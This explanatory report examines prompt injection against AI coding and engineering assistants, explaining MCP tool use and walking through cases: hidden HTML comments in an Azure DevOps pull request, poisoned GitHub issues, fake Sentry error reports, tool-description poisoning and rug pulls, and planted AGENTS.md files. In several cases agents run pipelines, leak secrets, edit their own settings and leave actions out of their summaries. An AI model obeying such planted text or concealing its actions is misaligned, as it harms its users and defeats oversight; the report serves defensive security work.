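# Prompt injection and unauthorised tool calls in AI assistants embedded in engineering tools

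## What can an AI assistant in an engineering tool do, and what is prompt injection?

An AI assistant in an engineering tool is a language model that reads project data and acts on it through other software. The data include tickets, build logs, requirements, drawings, and pull requests, which are proposed code changes waiting for review. The assistant might open a ticket, rerun a build, or swap one component for another in a product's parts list. Prompt injection is an attack on these assistants and on most other software that feeds outside text to a language model. Someone plants instructions in the material the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from the user.

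### From a request to an action

Suppose a developer types a request: find out why last night's build failed, and open a ticket about it. The model by itself can do neither. It takes in text and produces text, and as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains to developers who build on the company's Claude models, "The model never runs anything on its own." The software around the model does the running, in a cycle:

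1. The application sends the model the developer's request, together with a list of tools. For each tool the list gives a name, a description and the form its arguments must take.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that holds a tool's name and its arguments. Here it might name a tool that fetches build logs and give the identifier of last night's job. So far this is still only text.
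3. The application, or a server it talks to, carries out the call, typically with the developer's own credentials, and gets the log back.
4. The application sends everything to the model again: the original request, the model's reply, and now the log.
5. The model either proposes another call (here, one that creates the ticket) or writes a final answer. The application keeps going round for as long as the model keeps proposing calls.

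The risk arises at step 4. In Anthropic's format, the application wraps the log in a labelled block but sends that block inside a message with the user's role. All of it enters the model's context, which is the text the model works from when it writes its next reply. The model's input therefore includes text written by anyone who contributed to the log.

Ordinary code runs between steps 2 and 3 and can refuse a tool call. This is the natural place for a policy check, which decides outside the model whether to allow the call, block it or ask a person before it runs. For some tools, the company using the assistant cannot add this check. When Claude searches the web, for instance, Anthropic runs the whole cycle on its own servers, sometimes several times, and the application usually learns of the searches only afterwards.

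### The Model Context Protocol

Most of the products described below connect to assistants through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. A toolmaker builds one connection, and any assistant that supports the standard can use it. By May 2026, the US National Security Agency was calling MCP the de facto standard in its security guidance paper, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of that July's revision, reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Automated installs inflate such figures, so they are a poor measure of how many people use MCP.

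The standard has three roles, which Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out. The host is the AI application itself. For every outside system it wants to use, the host creates an MCP client, and each client talks to exactly one MCP server. The server offers the tools and carries them out; the client requests the calls. Two kinds of message do most of the work. With the first, the client asks the server which tools it has and receives their names, descriptions and argument forms. With the second, it calls one of them. (The descriptions go into the model's context along with everything else, which makes them another place to plant instructions, a trick that security researchers call tool poisoning.)

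MCP's designers intended that no server should be able to read the whole conversation or see into another server. But the host gives a single model what all the servers return, so text from the error-monitoring server can still influence a call to the code-hosting server, even though the two servers are not connected.

The standard also recommends human consent to tool calls without requiring it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own initiative. It says there "SHOULD" always be a person who can deny a call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so a product can follow the standard without ever asking anyone. The NSA found that some implementations do not support building in such approvals, and that a server which users have already approved can often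 change what it does, or what data it reaches, without fresh approval.

### What the assistants can reach

GitHub, where many teams host and review their code, offers a Copilot cloud agent that researches a repository, changes the code and opens a pull request for a person to review. A second assistant comments on pull requests, and GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced that all paying Copilot users can now let it draw on issue trackers and documentation through MCP. GitHub restricts those MCP calls to reading, which limits the damage. A planted instruction could still slant the review, though, and people rely on reviews when deciding whether to merge code.

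Atlassian runs an MCP server that lets an assistant search, create and edit work items in Jira, Atlassian's issue tracker, and move them between stages. The server also gives the assistant access to Bitbucket, the company's code host, including its pull requests and build pipelines.

A build pipeline is the automated sequence that compiles, tests and often deploys a program. CircleCI, which runs such pipelines for other companies, has two MCP servers. The hosted one can read logs and rerun or cancel a workflow. The other runs on the developer's machine and exposes CircleCI's entire command-line program, including project settings and environment variables (where teams often keep passwords). CircleCI tells users that the assistant decides which tools to call, in what order and with which arguments. It advises them to check before confirming a rerun or cancellation, because either one changes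 the real state of a build.

Sentry collects errors and crashes from running software, and its MCP server passes them to an assistant for diagnosis. The assistant can also make a tool call that starts Seer, Sentry's own AI agent. Error reports deserve some suspicion because they often contain the input that made the program fail, which may have come from a stranger.

Assistants also help design physical products. PTC (2026) released an MCP server for Onshape, its computer-aided design system, in August. With it, an engineer describes a design feature in plain words, and a coding model writes, tests and debugs the program that produces the feature. Product-lifecycle systems hold the official record of what a product consists of. Siemens' *From engineering change to BOM execution* describes an agent inside Teamcenter, the company's product-lifecycle system, that edits bills of materials (the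 structured lists of every part in a product) and starts formal engineering changes. One instruction can replace a component everywhere it occurs. Siemens has a person confirm updates to the bill of materials.

In network operations, the assistant's actions affect live equipment. HPE (2026) has extended its Marvis system, which it markets as "self-driving", to more of its network products. The system's actions include fixing faults on wired ports.

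### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model. For example, a stranger chatting with a company's support bot may try to get it to ignore its developers' instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves text somewhere the assistant will read it later, and need never interact with the assistant. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score applicants' CVs. One applicant has hidden an instruction in their CV for the model to approve them.

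Indirect prompt injection is the greater risk for engineering teams. The person typing to the assistant is usually a colleague who could do the same things by hand, but far more people can put text into a public issue, a customer's bug report or an error message. These are all untrusted content, meaning anything the assistant reads that someone other than its user or operator could have written. An error log that a developer pastes into the chat is also untrusted, because the developer didn't write it.

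Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although people often confuse them. In jailbreaking, someone, normally the model's own user, gets the model to do what its maker trained it to refuse. An injected instruction need not be objectionable in itself. Approving a pull request, for example, is a proper task for an assistant, and safety training gives the model no reason to refuse it. The problem is that the request came from someone without the authority to make it. Some attacks combine the two techniques, but a model that resists jailbreaking well may still be easy to inject.

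Jonathan Cefalu of the security company Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022, calling it "command injection", and the programmer Simon Willison popularised the present name that September. Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in 2023 and demonstrated working attacks on several AI systems. David C noted that OWASP, a non-profit that ranks the most serious software weaknesses, puts prompt injection first among attacks on applications built on language models.

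### Why the old fix does not carry over

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written program builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into the middle of a command. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can then make the database run it. SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010. It is now rare, largely because developers adopted parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the value for the blank separately. The database engine never treats the value as a command, whatever it contains.

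Unlike a database, a language model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one. Developers can put tags around the untrusted part, train the model to give the user's instructions priority, or scan the text for attacks beforehand. David C describes all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that does not have one. The tags are more tokens in the same sequence. Training can make a model very likely to treat the tagged text as data, but it does not guarantee this the way a database's rule does.

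Unlike a database, which never needs to treat a customer's name as a command, an AI assistant often has to follow directions in what it reads. If a developer tells it to fix the bug in a ticket, it must do roughly what the ticket describes. So even if the assistant could perfectly distinguish the developer's words from the ticket's, it would still have to work out which of the ticket's directions the developer wanted it to follow.

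David C mostly hedges, writing that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never have a proper fix of the kind SQL injection has, though at one point he says outright that the risk cannot be mitigated. The hedged claim is better supported, because the argument shows only that today's models offer no guarantee. Testing is needed to find out how often a given attack succeeds against a given model. The argument also applies only to the model, and the code that handles a proposed call before it runs can still apply fixed rules. David C wants designers to put most of their effort there, into safeguards that limit what the system can do even after an attacker has fooled the model.

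### Permitted by the credentials, and still unauthorised

David C suggests replacing the SQL comparison with an older idea, the confused deputy, which is a program that has legitimate permissions and is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. The assistant fits this description well because it has the developer's access, while an attacker who writes a malicious ticket has none. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently" confusable. He tells designers to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker the assistant's tools directly.

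On that assumption, the assistant's level of access matters a great deal, and users tend to grant a lot. The NSA gives the example of GitHub's MCP server. Once a user grants it blanket access, tools could read from the user's private repositories and publish to public ones without the user knowing.

An unauthorised tool call is one that neither the user's request nor the organisation's policy permits, even if the credentials allow it. Suppose a release manager asks an assistant to summarise a customer's bug report that contains a planted instruction. The assistant writes the summary but also follows the instruction and moves a different ticket to "approved for release". Jira allows the change because the manager's account has permission to approve releases, and the ticket's history shows the manager's name. This is consistent with Atlassian's assurance that its server never grants access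 beyond what the user already has. The call is still unauthorised, because the manager asked only for a summary and the company's policy does not let customers approve its releases.

A model can make an unauthorised call without being attacked, for example by misreading an honest request and cancelling the wrong build. A successful injection may also involve no tool call, and instead distort a summary or code review that someone then relies on. The user's request doesn't always make clear which actions are authorised. "Summarise this report" does not cover approving a release, but when a manager types "sort this ticket out", it is hard to tell exactly which actions they have permitted.

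## How does text in a project record lead to an unauthorised tool call?

On 21 July 2026 the security company Manifold Security published a working attack on Azure DevOps, a Microsoft product in which companies track work, host code, run pipelines and keep internal wikis. Microsoft offers an MCP server that lets an assistant do much of what a developer does there by hand. In the demonstration, the attacker's only input was a pull request. When a developer asked an assistant to review it, the assistant copied a confidential page from another project to a place where the attacker could read it.

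*Invisible Ink* (2026), a post by the security vendor Secure.com, gives the fullest account of the steps and names some of the tools. Underhill's *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (2026) is shorter and differs on a couple of points.

### The Azure DevOps attack, step by step

In Manifold's scenario, the attacker contributes to one project but has no rights in the company's Payments project. The attacker could be a contractor or someone who has taken over a contractor's account. They open a pull request with a small, ordinary code change and a description. Azure DevOps lets people write descriptions in Markdown, a simple formatting notation. Markdown permits HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that browsers do not display.

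Francisco Rosales, the Manifold researcher who built the demonstration, put instructions for the assistant in one of these comments. He told it to approve the pull request, run the production release pipeline in Payments, open a wiki page of production secrets, and post the page's contents as a comment on the pull request. He also told it to leave all of this out of its summary to the reviewer.

Up to this point the attacker has used only their own permissions, and contributors are expected to write descriptions. No safeguard has shown the human reviewer that the description contains more than the web page displays.

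A developer then asks for a review. The assistant uses the developer's credentials to call the tool that fetches the pull request, as the developer wanted. The tool gets the description through Azure DevOps' API, the interface that programs use instead of the web page. The API returns the comment word for word, so the assistant reads a different version of the record from the one the developer sees.

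Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions. Microsoft had added it to the tools that return pipeline output and wiki pages, but not to the tool that returns pull request descriptions. Marking the wiki page did not help, because the attacker wanted to steal that page and had put the instructions elsewhere. According to Underhill, the researchers think spotlighting makes injection harder but still possible, so adding it to every tool might not have stopped the attack either.

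The first planted instruction was to approve the pull request, which would use the developer's right to vote on it. The evidence is weakest for this step. *Invisible Ink* reports that the agent followed every instruction, but it does not list a vote among the agent's tool calls, and Underhill does not mention the approval. Microsoft (2026) announced in an April update that it had added a pull-request voting tool to the hosted version of the server. Many teams require a second person's approval before code can merge. An assistant that votes under the reviewer's name satisfies that rule even if no second person has read the code. Letting the assistant recommend approval but leaving the vote to a human would guard against this.

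Next the assistant started the release pipeline in Payments. Underhill writes only that the agent "accessed" a pipeline, which is a weaker claim than saying it ran one. The attacker had no rights in Payments, but the developer did, and Azure DevOps checked the developer's rights. Nothing confined the assistant to the project whose code it was reviewing. It also had access to pipeline tools, which a code review rarely needs.

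The assistant then fetched the secret wiki page, again with the developer's permission and again because nothing restricted it to one project. In the same April update, Microsoft described adding labels to show which of the server's tools only read, which can destroy something and which deal with the outside world. An application could use labels like these to decide when to stop and ask the user. But a rule that allowed all reads without asking would have allowed this one, and whether a read does any harm depends on where the text goes afterwards.

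In this case, text from the wiki page went into a comment on the attacker's pull request. The developer was entitled to read the page and post the comment, so both calls were allowed. Neither a person nor software compared who could read the page with who could read the comment. People who work across several projects routinely make that comparison when they decide not to paste something from a restricted project into an open one. To do the same, a policy check would have needed the source of the comment's text as well as the identity of the person posting it.

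The last instruction, to keep quiet, required no permission. It worked because the developer relied on the assistant's summary of its actions. A log from the software that executed the calls would have shown a pipeline run and a wiki read unrelated to the review. The stolen text was visible on the pull request under the developer's name, but the attacker could have copied it long before a colleague noticed.

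Manifold got the whole chain to work with two assistants, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, so the problem isn't specific to one product. Neither account gives the number of attempts or reports whether the assistants asked the developer to confirm any of the calls. Whether they asked matters a lot, because a developer who is reviewing a small code change has a fair chance of becoming suspicious when asked to confirm a production release in Payments. That check is missing when the developer has told the assistant to stop asking, or when a review bot starts by itself with no developer present.

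### Has Microsoft fixed it?

Manifold reported the flaw to Microsoft's security response team, which acknowledged and triaged it. Triage sorts reports by urgency and commits Microsoft to very little. *Invisible Ink*, dated the day after Manifold's disclosure, reported that no fix had shipped and that the flaw had no CVE number, the identifier security teams normally use to track a vulnerability. Two weeks later, on 5 August, Microsoft's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server is generally available* (2026) announced the hosted version's general release and mentioned neither the flaw nor a fix. A team that uses either version would be wise to treat the flaw as unfixed until it has checked how its own server returns pull request descriptions.

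Switching from the local server, which developers run themselves, to the hosted one may not fix the problem. Manifold's test with Claude Code almost certainly used the local server, because Claude Code could not yet sign in to the hosted one in August. But Microsoft had just aligned the two sets of tools and promised to keep their features matched, so the hosted server plausibly has the same gap, though this doesn't prove it.

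The hosted server handles identity better. InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026) reports the case made for it by Farhan Shahnewaz, a Microsoft engineer: users sign in through Microsoft's identity service, so there is no access token in a configuration file to steal, and the assistant gets exactly the developer's permissions. This gives no protection against Manifold's attack, which requires only those permissions. Reviewers also tend to be more senior than the people whose code they review and to have access to more projects, so an attacker can usually reach more by using a reviewer's access.

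Defra, the UK government's environment department, uses the server, and its guidance, *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, warns that someone could hide instructions in a bug report or work item and that an assistant might carry them out. The guidance adds that, even without an attacker, the server's code search is good enough that an assistant looking for something else might find passwords that programmers left in a repository.

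### Three cases that need less access

Manifold's attacker at least needed an account in one of the company's projects. In three other cases the attacker can be a complete stranger.

Invariant Labs, a security research company, disclosed the first in May 2025. It concerned the MCP server for GitHub. *Exploiting the Model Context Protocol* (Securing Intelligence, 2025) describes the server as an open-source integration with about 14,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Invariant planted instructions in an issue on a public repository, where anyone can file one. When the repository's owner asked an assistant to look through the open issues, the assistant read the planted text, fetched data from the owner's private repositories and posted it in a pull request on the public one. One set of credentials covered both the private repositories and the public one, and nothing restricted the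 assistant to the repository it had been asked about. The NSA's warning about blanket access to this server describes the same weakness.

Securing Intelligence calls this a critical vulnerability in the integration, which is a bit misleading if it leads people to wait for a patch. The server used valid credentials to do things those credentials allowed, and a version without bugs could have done the same. The owner could have prevented the leak by giving the assistant credentials for only the public repository.

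The second case uses Sentry, the error-tracking service. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 2026) describes an attack it calls agentjacking. A website that uses Sentry usually has a project identifier in its public source code so that the application can send error reports. As Hackread's *Agentjacking* explains, that identifier also lets an outside attacker submit a report of an error that never happened. Tenet formatted the fake report so that the planted text resembled Sentry's own advice on fixing the problem. When a developer asked a coding assistant to look into the error, the assistant fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the attacker's code on the developer's machine.

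The harmful tool call in this case was a command run on the developer's computer, not a call to Sentry. Coding assistants can usually run such commands because they need to run tests and install packages, and the fake report led the assistant to run the attacker's code. That code then has the same access to the machine as the developer, which often includes saved credentials for code repositories and other services. Sentry responded by filtering out particular strings of text, but conceded that the underlying design remained a problem.

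Tenet found 2,388 organisations exposed and saw more than 100 agents act on injected text. An exposed organisation is one that a stranger could reach in this way, whether or not anyone there ever asks an assistant about the fake error. The agents are better evidence because they did act on the text. Tenet also described the attack as invisible to every security control, a claim no one could have tested. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* points out that Tenet's business is securing AI agents, and it attributes the phrase "new class of attack" to Tenet without adopting it. Agentjacking is indirect prompt injection through an entry point that is unusually easy for strangers to reach.

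In the third case, the attack doesn't need a developer's request either. GitHub Actions runs automated jobs on a repository, and some teams use it to start an AI agent whenever someone opens an issue or a pull request. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, which showed that outsiders could put instructions in the titles and text these agents read and get the agents to leak the repository's API keys and access tokens. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Guan worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. They confirmed the attack on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

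The name is a play on "command and control", the channel through which malware receives orders and sends back stolen data. Attackers normally have to run a server for this, and defenders look for traffic to it. In Guan's attack, the orders arrive as ordinary GitHub text. According to VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*, the stolen keys can come back in a comment or commit, so all the traffic is with GitHub, which the job has to contact anyway.

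The attacker's access can also last longer if credentials are stolen. In the Azure DevOps and GitHub MCP cases, the attacker could use a person's access only while the assistant was working. In Comment and Control, the agent held the repository's keys, and a stolen key works until someone revokes it. The attacker can use it directly, with no assistant involved and no planted text to find. The same is true of saved credentials that an attacker copies from a developer's machine through agentjacking.

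| Case | Who can write the text | What starts the reading | What the assistant can do | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure DevOps (July 2026) | A contributor to one project | A developer asks for a review | Run pipelines, read wikis and post comments wherever the developer can | Researchers, as a demonstration |
| GitHub MCP (May 2025) | Anyone, through a public issue | The owner asks about open issues | Read private repositories and write to public ones | Researchers, as a demonstration |
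| Agentjacking (June 2026) | Anyone who finds the site's Sentry identifier | A developer asks about an error | Run commands on the developer's machine | Researchers, with more than 100 agents acting on the text |
| Comment and Control (April 2026) | Outside contributors | An automated job, often with no request from a person | Use the repository's keys and post to GitHub | Researchers, as a demonstration |

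All four attacks come from security researchers, and none is evidence that criminals have stolen from a company this way. Agentjacking is the closest to a real-world attack because so many agents acted on planted text, although Tenet says it breached nothing.

There is some evidence that people outside the usual circle of published demonstrations are interested in this attack. In June 2026 Microsoft (2026) described an unnamed actor who had tried it on a live workflow by hiding instructions in a GitHub issue, using the same kind of invisible HTML comment as Rosales. The target was a fork (a separate copy) of a major open-source documentation project. Its workflow automatically started an AI bot whenever anyone opened an issue, and the bot could search the repository, read its files and open pull requests. The instructions were meant to cause cross-site scripting, an attack in which a website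 serves malicious code that runs in its visitors' browsers. Microsoft believes the actor was using the fork to find out which payloads work "before disclosing or exploiting them", which would fit either a criminal preparing an attack or a researcher preparing a report.

### What the cases have in common

Simon Willison, who popularised the term "prompt injection", uses "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes these attacks possible. The assistant can read private data, takes in untrusted content, and can send data out. Manifold's assistant met all three conditions because it could read the Payments wiki, took in the pull request description, and could post comments.

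Willison's list is about data theft, and engineering teams need a slightly wider one. If the developer in Manifold's demonstration had switched off the tool for posting comments, the wiki page would not have leaked. But the assistant could still have started a release in Payments, and perhaps approved the attacker's code, and neither action sends data anywhere. The third condition should therefore be a way to change or send data. The second should cover authority as well as secrets, because the right to approve code is worth hijacking even in a repository with nothing confidential in it. The bot on the documentation fork, for example, appealed to an attacker because it could propose changes to pages that other people would later open.

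The three conditions are untrusted content, access to something valuable, and a way to change or send data, and they can come from different products. In the agentjacking case, Sentry's server supplied the untrusted text, while the coding assistant on the developer's machine supplied both the valuable access and the ability to act. A company that vetted its MCP servers one at a time could reasonably have approved Sentry's, since fetching error reports looks harmless. The danger comes from everything one model can reach in a single session, so someone has to review all the tools together to see it.

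*Invisible Ink* points out that most useful agents meet all three conditions, so removing one is harder than it sounds. It recommends, among other things, a token that covers only the project under review, and a review assistant without tools for pipelines, wikis or comments. The narrower token would have stopped most of Manifold's attack, because the pipeline and the wiki page were both in Payments. It would not have prevented the approval, because the pull request was in the attacker's own project. Removing the comment tool is a bigger sacrifice, because many teams want a review bot for its comments. It may also be unnecessary once the token is narrow enough. An assistant that can read only one project has little to post there that the project's contributors couldn't already see, unless the project has restricted pages.

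An assistant that investigates Sentry errors has to read untrusted content, because the service exists to collect reports triggered by strangers. The developer can more easily limit what the assistant does after reading a report, for instance by having it propose commands instead of running them. An automated agent that reads outsiders' issues can often work without the repository's deployment keys. If it calls a paid model, it still needs a key for that, which must be stored where the agent's own commands can't read it.

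*Invisible Ink* also suggests scanning descriptions for HTML comments before an assistant sees them. This takes little effort and is worth doing, because reviewers have little use for text that only a machine can see. But it only addresses text hidden in comments and doesn't change the three conditions. Tenet's fake error report relied on looking like Sentry's own advice, and a developer who opened it might have believed it too.

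## How can tool descriptions, plugins and instruction files carry the attack?

An AI assistant automatically reads the description of every tool on every MCP server it uses before it opens its first ticket or pull request. A coding assistant usually also reads an instruction file from the folder it started in, and plugins may add more text. Users rarely look at this text, and an attacker who manages to change it doesn't have to wait for someone to ask about a particular record.

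### Poisoned tool descriptions

An MCP server's author writes the descriptions of its tools, and the client passes them to the model. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the MCP standard does not require clients to check these descriptions, and that five of the seven clients examined did not check them. In tool poisoning, a dishonest server author exploits this gap by writing descriptions that include instructions unrelated to choosing a tool.

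Willison explained the basic form of the attack with a tool that adds two numbers. The tool has an extra argument for a note, and the attacker uses the description to make the model copy a private file into that argument. The attacker receives the file, while the tool still returns the correct sum to the user.

In this form the model has to call the attacker's tool, so a user who never needs a sum is safe. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a version without that limit. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer connected an assistant to a legitimate MCP server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages, and to a second server they controlled, whose only tool returned a random fact. In that tool's description they wrote that the assistant should use a different phone number and include the user's chat history when sending a WhatsApp message. The assistant did so the next time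 the user asked it to send a message. It never called the fact tool, and the two servers never exchanged any data. Sandboxing the malicious server would not have helped, because the attack only required the model to read the tool's description.

kayssel, in *MCP Security*, describes this kind of attack as a malicious server offering a tool with the same name as a trusted one. Invariant's tool had a name of its own, so a check for duplicate names would have missed it.

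Invariant also hid the poisoned description from the user. Some clients show descriptions when a user first connects a server, so the server sent a harmless one first. It sent the poisoned one the second time it started, and the client did not ask for approval again. Security researchers call this a rug pull. A server can also change its descriptions without restarting, because MCP lets it notify the client mid-session that its tools have changed, and the client then fetches the new descriptions. As kayssel points out, the protocol gives descriptions no version number or fingerprint, and the change does not trigger a new approval.

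The assistant asked the user to confirm the WhatsApp message, but the confirmation box showed only a bare phone number and the start of the message, which looked like a short greeting. Users need to see all the arguments of a tool call to catch a bad one.

The researchers then tried a similar theft without a malicious server, by sending the victim a WhatsApp message that contained the instructions. This also worked, but they had to adapt the text and found it slightly harder. One explanation they offer is that models learn to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions. If so, an attacker would do better to put instructions in a tool description than in a ticket. The test dates from April 2025, and today's models may behave differently.

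On 30 June 2026, Microsoft's incident response team published another example, in which the user wants the assistant to call the poisoned tool. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* (2026) summarises it. A finance agent has access to vendor records, email and an outside service that adds details to invoices. The service's MCP server keeps its name and visible summary, but its full description changes. The new description contains instructions for the agent to collect data on unpaid invoices and attach it to a call to the service.

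In a log, this attack would look like an approved agent calling an approved tool. The only thing wrong would be the arguments, which contain more data than the job needs. An engineering team runs the same risk if its assistant looks up part numbers in an outside database. A change to the lookup tool's description could lead the assistant to send the whole bill of materials instead of just a part number.

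### Instruction files that load by themselves

Coding assistants are designed to load instruction files and follow them in every session. A team uses these files to explain how to run its tests and which libraries to use. Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), Cursor and several others look for a file named AGENTS.md. Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md. Since September it has also read AGENTS.md when there is no CLAUDE.md, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026). Marking untrusted text, as Microsoft does with spotlighting, helps little here because the assistant is supposed to obey the file, so the file's safety depends on who wrote it.

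On 22 October 2026 Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, reported finding a malicious instruction file on a customer's computer. Its software had stopped a coding agent from installing function-color, a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* traces the install instruction to an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent was running. The 13 KB file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, with the install step near the end. Forever Security says it blocked the installation before any code ran, so this is evidence of an attempt, not of a successful theft. It is stronger evidence of real attackers than a staged demonstration because the researchers found the file on a real machine and did not write it themselves.

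Nobody knows how the file got there. The researchers Gal Weizman and Omer Samet demonstrated one possible way, in which a web page saves a file to Downloads without a click, with a name and contents set by the page. In *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, the security engineer Marc David (2026) cautions that this may not be what happened to the customer. The download is also less silent than Forever suggests, since in a test David cites, Chrome, Edge and Firefox showed a notification and Brave asked for approval first.

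According to David, the campaign behind function-color delivers malware to Windows computers, but the planted file used a macOS program to install it. Whoever wrote the file may have been careless or still experimenting.

Weizman and Samet then ran the attacker's file against Codex in an isolated virtual machine. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that once someone opened Codex in that folder and gave it any task, it changed its own settings and installed the package. The attack worked in more than 90% of attempts. In most attempts, the researchers replaced the malware with a harmless program that opens the calculator, and they ran the real package only once. The substitution probably matters little because the test was whether Codex would obey, although it would not show whether an assistant might recognise the name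 of a known malicious package and refuse.

Claude Code followed the planted instructions about half the time, but in a different attack. The attacker had written the original file for Codex, so the researchers wrote their own CLAUDE.md, with instructions to send Claude Code's requests through their server, disguised as a company's internal gateway. Each request carries the user's login token, so the server's owner can take over the account. The server can also answer in place of Anthropic's model and send the assistant commands to run. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve a change like this. The researchers found it much harder to fool than Codex, which may well be true, but the two percentages can't show by how much because the files and their goals differed.

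That attack lasts because it changes Codex's settings. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) explains that the file had Codex register a new MCP server in its global configuration, which applies to the whole computer. A local MCP server is a program that Codex starts with each session, so the attacker's command runs every time the developer opens Codex, in any project, even after they have deleted the AGENTS.md file. The attacker has to fool the model only once. In the Claude Code test, the change affected only one project's settings, but the attacker can use a stolen login token from any computer.

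Forever says about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. Its customers are companies, so the figure doesn't mean half of all developers do. People have ordinary reasons to start an agent there, such as tidying the folder or working on a file they just downloaded.

Forever Security goes too far when it also argues that an agent following the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as intended, so OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch. Codex follows the file only in trusted folders, and Markovic explains that Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. OpenAI could have Codex ask again when a new instruction file appears, or require a person's approval before the agent edits its own settings. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had shipped three fixes in six months for a related problem, injection through configuration files.

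### Plugins, packages and ordinary supply-chain flaws

A plugin can combine these routes. It may contain skills (written instructions that the model loads for a particular kind of task), scripts and a connection to an MCP server. Red Hat (2026) notes that a user agrees to all of this once, when installing the plugin. Every component then has the user's full permissions, with no sandbox.

A malicious plugin can carry a prompt injection. It can also contain code that does the harm directly, which is an ordinary supply-chain attack of a kind that long predates AI assistants. Only prompt injection depends on the model obeying planted instructions, so the AGENTS.md attack would fail against a model that never obeys them, while Plugin4Shell would still work.

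The security company AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell on 17 September 2026. It concerns pinning, a safeguard in which a marketplace reviews a plugin's code and records the hash of the version it approved. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the content, so even a small edit changes it. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version but never verified that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code while the plugin still appeared to be pinned to the approved version. Claude Code and Codex also update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a plugin long after a developer had installed it.

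Companies have to update the assistant itself, because the missing check belongs there and a stricter marketplace can't fully make up for its absence. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) lists the fixed versions as Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it.

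A more conventional attack followed on 29 October. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that the extension marketplace of the code editor Cursor carried a backdoored copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. An Anthropic employee said that the company's own channels were unaffected. The attackers did not have to fool a model here either, because the harmful code was in the extension.

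Injection and supply-chain attacks can also work together. Researchers at NVIDIA built a compromised code library that detects when it is running inside Codex and writes a malicious AGENTS.md file. Codex follows the file's instructions, adding a five-minute delay to the program it is working on and omitting the change from its pull request summary. OpenAI replied that this adds no significant risk beyond that of a compromised library. Its argument is reasonable because such a library already runs code and could edit the program directly. But developers expect an assistant to change their code and often rely on its summary, so they may overlook a malicious edit by the assistant.

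Criminals already use assistants' settings to keep their malware running. Trent reports that malware from the Shai-Hulud family, which spreads through software packages, has added commands to Claude Code's settings that run when a session starts. Removing the infected package can leave those commands behind. Trent also describes an intrusion that the security company Mandiant reported in September 2026. An attacker hijacked a coding assistant's session at a software provider, and the assistant recommended a poisoned package. A worm from the Shai-Hulud family later spread through about 100 of the provider's repositories. Whether the intrusion counts as prompt injection depends on how the attacker took over the session.

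It is hard to say how common malicious add-ons are. Trent cites a study by the security company Snyk that found at least one critical problem in about 13.4% of the skills it examined, but these problems included exposed secrets, which are often accidents. A later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, or roughly one in 600. Huang and colleagues cite a survey of 1,899 open-source MCP servers that found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of them, but those servers aren't necessarily run by criminals.

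### Checks before a session starts

Defenders have one advantage here: a security team can check MCP servers, plugins and instruction files in advance. A large company may receive thousands of new tickets, comments and log lines a day, too many for anyone to read before an assistant does. It has far fewer servers, plugins and instruction files, and they change less often.

The team first needs an inventory. According to TechRepublic, Microsoft advises companies to list approved publishers and servers, switch off any setting that allows all MCP connections, and enable only the tools each agent needs. The inventory should also cover developers' own machines, because the AGENTS.md file that Forever found was not in a code repository. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* suggests looking for unfamiliar MCP servers in Codex's global configuration and for an unexpected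 network address in Claude Code's project settings. If an agent has already followed a planted file, someone must remove the changed settings by hand and replace the login tokens.

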